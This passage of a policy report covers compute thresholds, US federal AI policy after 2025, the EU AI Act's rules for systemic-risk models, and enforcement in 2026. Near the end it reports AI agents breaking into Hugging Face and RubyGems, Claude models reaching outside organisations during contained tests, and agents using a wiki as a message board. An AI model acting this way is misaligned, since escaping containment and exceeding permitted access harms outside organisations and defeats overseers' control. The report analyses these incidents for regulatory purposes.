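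Even at the slow rate, a fixed compute threshold no longer covers such a model within a year. The central estimate may also overstate how much compute a follower needs to catch up, because Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. They assumed that gains are equally large at every scale of compute but lacked the data to test this.

Hardware monitoring also becomes less effective as training efficiency improves. If efficiency rises sixfold each year, then in two years a cluster one thirty-sixth of the size threshold in Biden's order could train an equally capable model in the same time, and its owner would not have to report it.

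Whether the compute threshold should be lowered depends on the law's purpose. Legislators in 2023 and 2024 hoped that one number would serve two purposes. If the purpose is to guard against a fixed ability, such as guiding a novice through the production of a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as models need less training compute to acquire that ability. If it is to monitor the most advanced models, whose abilities are not yet known, the threshold should track the compute used to train them, which may mean raising it when leading developers use more. The EU defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which suggests a threshold that moves with them, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no less dangerous once a newer model exists.

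Thresholds also leave out what a developer adds after training, such as tools or extra computing power when the model answers, and some risks have little to do with a model's size. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek's latest models at the time were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, although CAISI had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models.

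### Most Claude models of 2026 were under 10^26

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026). He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

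In 2025 Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would therefore have fallen below both the compute and cost thresholds in SB 1047.

The low figures include compute used for reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from Anthropic reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. backslashN sees very bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since a frontier model may need less hardware than the monitors are looking for. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the post, is less alarmed. "Most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26, and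 he guesses that a model at Fable's level would still need about that much even with the newest methods. His figures are guesses, but his point is fair, because a treaty should be judged against the compute behind the most dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic has not published compute figures for each model.

Nesov's record also shows how hard it is to verify compute from outside. He had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 operations, and had to revise his assumptions after the announcement. Kaplan notes that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. A data centre is hard to hide, and an outsider can count its chips, but does not know how many were serving customers or running experiments, or whether the developer used lower-precision arithmetic, which usually doubles a chip's speed. A regulator who wants the true figure needs access to the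 company's records.

If Biden's order were still in force, its general threshold of 10^26 would not have required Anthropic to report most of its 2026 models. SB 1047 would have exempted them as well. SB 53 partly addresses this by treating a company as a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold. But according to the National Law Review, the report due at release concerns new or substantially modified frontier models, and a Claude model under 10^26 does not qualify. The EU's lower threshold is more likely to cover these models. It may not cover all of them, since Anthropic says that many used considerably less than 10^26, but the Commission can designate models that fall below the threshold.

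### Other ways to decide who is covered

Every alternative to compute gives up something on California's list.

| Trigger | Does the developer know before training? | Can outsiders check? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Only with access to company records | Capable models trained efficiently |
| Cost of training | Roughly | Only with access to company records | The same models, and more of them as chips get cheaper |
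| Company revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Usually | Well-funded start-ups with few sales |
| Research spending | Yes | Partly, from accounts | Small developers that copy or distil a leader's model |
| Measured capability | No | Yes, if testers have access | Dangers that no test covers, and models that underperform when tested |

Training cost is a poor substitute for training compute because it has the same weakness and also depends on chip prices. With the H100 figures above and a price of $2.50 an hour per chip, 10^26 operations cost about $174 million. If the price fell below $1.44, a model trained with exactly that much compute would drop under SB 1047's $100 million floor without any change in what it could do.

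Revenue is easier to check, and better algorithms do not affect it. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of affiliates. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version set the threshold at $100 million. Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor indicator of how dangerous the company's models are. A laboratory with billions in investment and no product could train a frontier model and stay exempt from those duties. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes the legislature's finding that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law.

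Measured capability comes closest to what legislators care about, and the American order of June 2026 uses it for cyber capabilities. But a developer learns the result only after training, when someone could already steal the weights. An early version of SB 1047, described in a California State Senate analysis, combined compute and capability. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained above that level in 2024. The second test would have covered models that matched that performance with less compute because of better algorithms, but developers would have had to predict their own benchmark scores to find out whether the law applied. The final bill left that test out.

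A single score can also hide a model's strength in one area. Ho and colleagues found that their scale predicted most benchmarks well, but that Claude models did better than expected on a coding test and worse on one that used images. A law aimed at cyberattacks would need a measure of coding ability.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. Kaplan welcomes the idea and published Anthropic's figures in response, but he warns that loss has drawbacks as a limit. For example, a developer could use reinforcement learning to make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining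 loss.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate the developer removes the need to classify each model. If the trigger is a company's yearly spending on AI research, the law covers the company's security, internal use of AI and unreleased models together, and it covers new models regardless of how they were trained. Companies could split themselves up to stay under the limit, which is why SB 1047 directed courts to disregard corporate structures designed to avoid liability.

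The weakness of an entity-based rule is that it can miss a small developer that reaches a dangerous capability cheaply, and Ho and colleagues' estimate suggests that this will become more common. Regulators could use spending to identify the few companies that need continuous supervision, and have a separate power to designate a dangerous model from anyone else. The EU already has the power to designate, but using it requires officials who can recognise such a model without waiting for its developer to tell them. For an open-weight model, they would have to do so before release.

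## The return to promotion in 2025

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, ending the requirement that developers report to the federal government on the training and testing of the largest models. His administration then recast AI policy as a race for dominance, though it kept the federal AI testing institute. In November, the European Commission, also citing competitiveness, proposed delaying AI Act rules on particular uses of AI but left the Act's rules on frontier models unchanged.

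### The revocation

The revocation was part of Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden-era orders, according to a note in the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It committed the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump called the earlier policies barriers to innovation and wanted AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order contains nothing on biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

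Cancelling Biden's order did not automatically undo what agencies had done under it, so Trump told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review every resulting policy and regulation and identify those that conflicted with the goal of US dominance in AI. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind them, offering exemptions until the changes were final. The advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan.

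Frontier developers' reporting duty ended as soon as Biden's order was revoked. The White House later explained that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This objection was to what the order might have led to, since it required frontier developers only to provide information.

### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy to other governments on February 11 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which followed the summits at Bletchley and Seoul. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety".

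Vance mainly argued that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He attributed America's lead to its open regulatory environment, and expected the country to attract over half of the world's roughly $700 billion in AI investment in 2028. In contrast, he complained that in Europe the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, burdened small firms with endless compliance costs, and that some had blocked European users. He also objected to AI companies promoting social agendas through their products.

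Vance argued that the companies asking for safety rules are often the ones that already dominate the market, so governments should ask whether a rule serves the public or the incumbent. That is a fair question about licensing, because a large company can absorb the cost of an application more easily than a small rival can. It hardly applies to the reporting duty that Trump had just revoked, because the "startups and the grad students" whom Vance promised to protect were far below Biden's reporting threshold.

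Near the end he added that safety concerns do not all "go out the window" but that "focus matters". The dangers he described came mostly from foreign governments that steal AI or use it for surveillance and propaganda. He promised to block such efforts and did not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

American business groups and free-market researchers welcomed the speech. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a "full-throated rejection" of European-style precaution. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, saw a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. The United States declined to sign the summit's joint declaration, and within days Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its testing institute.

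### The US institute becomes CAISI

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute never had the power to impose standards, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* that CAISI cannot issue regulations either.

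The department gave CAISI these tasks:

- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security
- concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons"
- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and follow the spread of foreign systems
- look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems
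- help industry write security guidelines and voluntary standards
- represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology

The word "demonstrable" favours dangers that a tester can already show. The examples leave out loss of control, though "such as" allows CAISI to study it. CAISI's task of opposing foreign regulation is odd for a testing body, because it makes CAISI an advocate for the companies whose models it is supposed to examine.

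Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted a statement that welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all". The testing tasks on the list mostly support the view that the core mission continued. The advocacy role fits Carvao's reading better, because lobbying foreign governments does not require a testing laboratory.

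### What the AI Action Plan dropped and kept

On July 23, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January. Most of the plan is about promoting AI, through measures such as faster permits for data centres, more electricity, exports of American AI and greater use of AI by government. The White House argued that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage".

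The AI Action Plan did not replace the reporting duty. It told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. It also ordered a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, to check whether they rested on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". It proposed limiting some federal money for states with restrictive AI laws, an early step in a longer dispute over whether federal policy should override state AI laws.

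Yet the White House devoted a section to testing frontier models for national-security risks. It accepted that the most powerful systems might soon pose new dangers in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI would test for these dangers with developers and with agencies that have the relevant expertise, and the government would recruit leading AI researchers to help.

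The reasoning behind this section helps explain why testing survived. The White House argued that because American companies lead, the risks in their models are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. An administration intent on winning the race therefore has good reason to keep testing as a way to gather intelligence.

The plan kept other safety measures too:

- **Research:** The White House conceded that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood". It proposed a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on explaining and controlling AI systems and making them harder to attack.
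- **Incident response:** Federal cybersecurity teams would add AI failures to their emergency procedures, and a new centre would share warnings about AI threats with operators of critical infrastructure.
- **Biosecurity:** Institutions that receive federal research money would have to use suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA that screen orders and verify customers. The White House wanted this enforced "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

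The strictest of these measures, the one on biosecurity, binds laboratories that buy genetic material, not companies that build AI. AI companies face no set consequence for a bad test result. This matters most for open-weight models, which the White House wanted to encourage. The White House left the decision to release one "fundamentally up to the developer", so CAISI could find a dangerous capability before a model was published and have no power to delay the release.

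People who worked on catastrophic risks were nonetheless relieved. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) listed the testing section first among the plan's promising recommendations, but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, also praised the tests and the planning for incidents in *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*. Steptoe's lawyers noted that the tests could eventually lead to rules, because the White House wanted regulators to explore using such evaluations when applying existing law.

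### Europe postpones its high-risk rules

Europe's debate about competitiveness had begun before Trump returned to office. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argued in a report to the European Commission that the EU had fallen behind the United States largely in digital technology, and that complicated rules were holding back its young companies. A year later he called for a pause in the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems.

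The Act's "high-risk" category is separate from systemic risk and depends mainly on what an AI system is for, so a frontier model is not high-risk merely because it is powerful. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, education, credit checks, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, so even a simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk. Annex I covers AI in products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices and toys.

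The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* on November 19, 2025. Its stated reasons were more practical than Vance's. Member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules, and the technical standards companies would follow to comply did not exist yet. According to a summary on IPEX, a platform where Europe's parliaments exchange documents, these delays could significantly raise compliance costs and slow innovation.

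Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal in May 2026. Parliament's announcement, carried in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, presented the new deadlines as a way to prevent legal uncertainty. Marilena Raouna, a minister from Cyprus, which was chairing the member states' negotiations, made a more economic argument. In CoinGeek's *EU lawmakers agree provisional deal on simplified AI rules*, she promised lower administrative costs and greater "digital sovereignty and overall competitiveness".

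The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of the main high-risk duties would have applied. It set these dates:

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
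| High-risk AI in Annex I products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |

The Act's general start date also remained August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

The delay could last much longer than the table shows for some high-risk systems. If a system is already on the market when the rules begin, the Act exempts it and later copies of the same design until its maker significantly changes that design. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

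The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates because the Omnibus amended only some parts of Article 113, which contains the Act's timetable, and not the part on these models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) says the Omnibus does not suspend or defer those duties, and the National Law Review adds that this includes the systemic-risk duties for the largest models. The Commission also had a weaker case for delaying these duties, because the models' developers already had a code of practice to follow.

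The Omnibus even gave the AI Office more responsibilities. With some exceptions, the office alone now supervises AI products built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group makes both. It can inspect and fine these companies, and add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until they comply. The law's preamble calls for enough permanent technical staff to do this work, but leaves funding to the EU's ordinary budget process.

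A post on the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* says that longer deadlines may be a sensible answer to practical bottlenecks but could leave citizens less protected at a critical time. That warning is justified for job applicants and borrowers, who must wait another 16 months for the Act's protections. It does not apply to the large-scale dangers of frontier models, because the postponed rules were not written to address them.

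### Testing continued, but reporting did not

The documents largely support the view that American rhetoric changed more than American testing did. In January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) described CAISI as testing the most advanced American and foreign models. CAISI remained a part of NIST that relied on voluntary agreements and could not block a release.

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists CAISI's published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and its preliminary assessment, with Britain's institute, of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. These show that CAISI is doing real testing, but all three models are Chinese, so they give outsiders little idea of how thoroughly it examines American ones. The Wilson Center also found no public evidence of how agencies use the results.

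The Wilson Center judged that, by late August 2026, the administration had finished a public output for seven of the plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. Another nine were in progress, and the center could not verify the remaining 33 from public information. The tougher biosecurity rule had not appeared. A 2024 screening framework still applied to federally funded research, but it relied on suppliers attesting to their own practices, an approach the White House had wanted to move beyond.

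The larger change was to reporting, because CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary. From January 2025, no federal rule required American developers to tell the US government about frontier models in training. From August 2025, developers offering such models in Europe were legally required to notify the European Commission.

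## The European Union's rules for models with systemic risk, 2025 to 2026

Since August 2, 2025, companies that put a new frontier model on the European market have had to work out how it could cause large-scale harm, reduce that risk, and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The Commission could not punish companies that ignored these duties until August 2, 2026, when it gained the power to demand documents, test models, order them off the market and fine their developers.

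Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of these models to test them, including by attacking them as an adversary would; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect both the models and the hardware they run on. Article 53 requires documents for nearly every general-purpose model, such as a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Article 54 requires companies from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. These articles do not specify how much testing is enough or how soon developers must report a theft.

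A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025, fills in those details. One chapter covers safety and security for models with systemic risk, and two others cover transparency and copyright. According to the safety chapter's chairs, independent experts including Yoshua Bengio led its drafting over nine months. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

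### Who signed, and what they gain

Most leading Western developers signed the code, but Meta did not (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*). The list of signatories that the European Commission (2025) published in August includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no large Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Mistral had missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework. By signing the code, it again promised a framework for any model with systemic risk, and the regulator can ask to see it.

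Meta refused to sign the code, arguing in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Act still applied to Meta, because Article 55 covers every developer of a model with systemic risk in the EU. A company that does not sign the code has to show by other adequate means that it complies.

The Commission says signatories get "reduced burden and increased legal certainty" (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*). In practice, the AI Office can check a signatory against a known list of measures, whereas it would have to study a company's own method from scratch. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine. These benefits are modest and probably worth most to companies that already had a safety framework and needed to change little.

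Developers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The extra time matters little for most frontier models, since their developers replace them within a year or so, but people can keep downloading an old open-weight model indefinitely.

### One model from plan to release

Harrow, an invented American company, has signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) and wants to sell a model called Harrow 2 in Europe. The dates and scores below are made up, but the steps come from the Act and the code's safety chapter.

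**Notification.** On January 5, Harrow's managers approve a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the Act's threshold. Harrow now knows the model will be covered, so it has two weeks to notify the Commission. It does so on January 19.

**Safety framework.** Harrow has to finish its framework within four weeks of notifying, by February 16, and at least two weeks before release. In it, Harrow must define tiers of risk, name the safeguards that each tier requires, estimate when its models will reach the next tier, and say who in the company is responsible. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days. METR (2025) provides a template with example wording that a company can start from.

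**Identifying risks.** The code requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Harrow must also look for other risks its model might create, including threats to fundamental rights. The Commission lists these threats among the large-scale harms that developers must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

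For each risk, Harrow writes scenarios describing how one of the model's abilities could lead to an injury. In one, a small criminal gang uses Harrow 2 to break into hospital networks.

**Testing.** Harrow runs light tests during training, at points it chose in advance, and a full assessment before release. Its testers must try hard to bring out the model's full abilities, because a model tested without tools may look weaker than it is. Qualified outsiders must also test Harrow 2, unless it is at least as safe as a model that has already been through the process, or Harrow searched early and found nobody suitable. In testing, Harrow 2 completes 7 of 10 simulated break-ins.

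**Deciding whether the risk is acceptable.** Harrow's framework sets the threshold for its third cyber tier at 8 break-ins out of 10. The code also requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. Harrow's margin is one break-in, so it treats a score of 7 as an 8 and may not release the model without the third tier's safeguards.

Harrow adds safeguards by training the model to refuse help with attacks, using a filter to detect such requests, and giving the strongest hacking functions only to customers whose identity it has checked. It must also protect the trained parameters. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that a company must state a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it means to keep out, including insiders. Harrow then reassesses the risk and accepts it.

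**Model report.** By the day of release, September 1, Harrow gives the AI Office a report with its test results, its reasons for judging the risk acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. If the office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company may submit an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days after release.

Harrow does not have to wait for an answer, because the AI Office neither approves the report nor issues a licence. If the office disagrees with Harrow's reasoning, it has to use its enforcement powers, probably after customers have the model.

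### Reporting a serious incident

The Act requires reports "without undue delay". The code turns this into a deadline for each kind of harm, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
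| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Suppose Harrow learns on November 3 that an attacker used Harrow 2 to wreck a water company's control equipment. Its first report is due by November 5. It must then update the authorities at least every four weeks, so the next report is due by December 3. If Harrow resolves the incident on December 20, the final report is due within 60 days, by February 18.

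A company with poor monitoring gets more time because its deadline is counted from a later date. The code partly makes up for this. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary (2025), signatories must monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report problems.

Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission holds that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. The paper compares this position to the EU's rules on data breaches and suggests it is too early to know whether the position will hold in practice.

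### The company decides how much risk is acceptable

Harrow needed extra safeguards because it had set its threshold at 8 break-ins. If it had set the threshold at 9, the model would have passed without them on the same score. The code requires a company to justify its tiers and make them measurable, but does not set the thresholds.

In other dangerous industries, regulators rather than operators decide how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

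Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do, not how likely anyone is to be hurt. Harrow's 7 out of 10 is a capability score. The risk at that score depends on how many criminals want to use the model, how well hospitals defend themselves and how often the filter fails, so the same score could mean a small risk one year and a large one the next.

Some developers judge a model by how much risk it adds to what is already available. Because that baseline can rise with each release, increases that look small individually can add up to a large one. If every new model is 10% riskier than the one before, the risk more than doubles after eight releases. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" effect, which is made worse because companies variously compare their models with human experts, their own previous model or a competitor's.

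They also found that companies often leave out the safety margin that the code requires, and rarely say how they would add up several risks. A model could fall just below the risk limits for biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation at once, and it is unclear whether anyone would consider the combined risk unacceptable.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision to developers for now, because loss of control has no accident record from which to calculate a rate, and a made-up probability could give false confidence. The code accepts estimates as loose as "moderate" for this reason. But a regulator can require all developers to use the same test and risk threshold, and to state a safety margin, without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that giving developers so much discretion could weaken the limits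 on AI agents. The missing safety margins are the easiest place for the AI Office to start, since it can check for them without deciding how much risk is tolerable.

### The Commission's powers and staff

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the main powers, which are in four articles of the Act.

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
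| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million, while a start-up with almost no sales could face one of €15 million. Refusing an information request is also punishable, as Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, and so is giving a misleading answer. These penalties matter because the AI Office gets most of its information from companies. Before ordering a measure, the Commission can open a formal dialogue with the company and make the commitments it offers binding.

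The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also announced a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on a model and suspect its developer of breaking the rules. These channels could reveal information that a company leaves out of its own reports.

The evaluation unit was small, with 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, gave a slightly higher figure earlier in the year, more than 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff, as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported 38 additional people for the office. By comparison, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030, according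 to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The Commission plans to fill part of the gap with a panel of scientists and specialised safety firms, but it will still have to choose what to look at first. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bertuzzi that enforcement "should not be headline-driven" and should cover fundamental rights as well as cyberattacks and loss of control. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, worried that the US government might treat action against an American developer as an attack on US commercial interests.

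### The incidents of summer 2026

The powers took effect during a series of accidents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to keep the models away from real systems.

On September 5, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. On September 11, researchers published an account of a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

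Accounts differ on how the EU found out about the July incidents. Commission officials told Reuters that both companies had informed them before the news became public. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. The officials were better placed to know what the Commission had received. If they are right, OpenAI told the Commission within five days of July 19, when its monitoring flagged the incident. That is within the code's time limit, although an informal briefing is not the same as a formal report.

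In the wiki case, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the incident on time. The Commission confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had filed a formal incident report but, as Euronews (2026) notes, did not disclose when. Cornelißen cites reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before the company publicly confirmed it.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office made its first formal requests on August 24. This date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU and who saw the process at first hand. Other reports give August 29 or September 1, but a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by August 26, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Virkkunen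 wrote about the requests on LinkedIn over the weekend of August 29, and AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported what the Commission said about them on September 1.

The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Some questions concerned copyright and training data. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), other questions, for developers of the most advanced models, covered protection against theft by people or by other AI systems, outside evaluators' access, what the company did with their advice, and how it monitors a model after release. It is not clear how many companies received these safety questions.

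The Commission had reason to want formal powers. In March an official had complained that larger developers were hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). But the August requests went mainly to companies that were not yet talking to the AI Office, and the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them.

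The European Commission hardened its tone on September 11, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. By then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The wait for Anthropic's model had lasted three months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

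In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had also received information requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office had found the documents that the two companies provided voluntarily to be insufficient. A request is only a first step, and by mid-October the Commission had not found that either company had broken the law.

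### Does the Act cover a model that is not on the market?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test, and that it is a stretch to treat an agent's escape as the company putting it into service.

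An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU.

Scannell's reading is closer to the main sentence of the exemption, which does not mention consequences. The Commission can cite another sentence in the same article, which excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption, since an agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and these break-ins were not planned.

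The Commission's reading also has a practical weakness. If the Act becomes enforceable only after a model escapes, the AI Office can punish a company for poor containment during a test but cannot inspect the containment beforehand, when an inspection would be most useful.

A model that a company used only in-house had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume such models are outside the Act, and the Commission's guidelines partly support her. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes much of the code for a product sold in Europe might qualify.

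*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines four ways to read the Act as covering internal use, and the objections to each. Apollo Research, Pistillo's employer, reads the testing exemption as ending once a company starts to use a model, even if only its own staff use it. A developer could still argue that the Act does not cover a model it never offers to anyone, because the Act covers AI systems that a company places on the market or puts into service, but mentions only placing on the market for general-purpose models.

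Even a broad reading of internal use might not settle the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test at the time, whatever else the company used the model for. If the hypothetical Harrow 2 had escaped in May, the Commission would already have had Harrow's notification and safety framework, because Harrow meant to sell the model in Europe. The Commission might have no documents for a research model that its developer never intends to release.

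The scientists who advise the AI Office told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may be going unreported. If the Commission fines a company over an escaped model, the company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which would have to decide where testing ends.

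## State laws in California, New York and Illinois, 2025 to 2026

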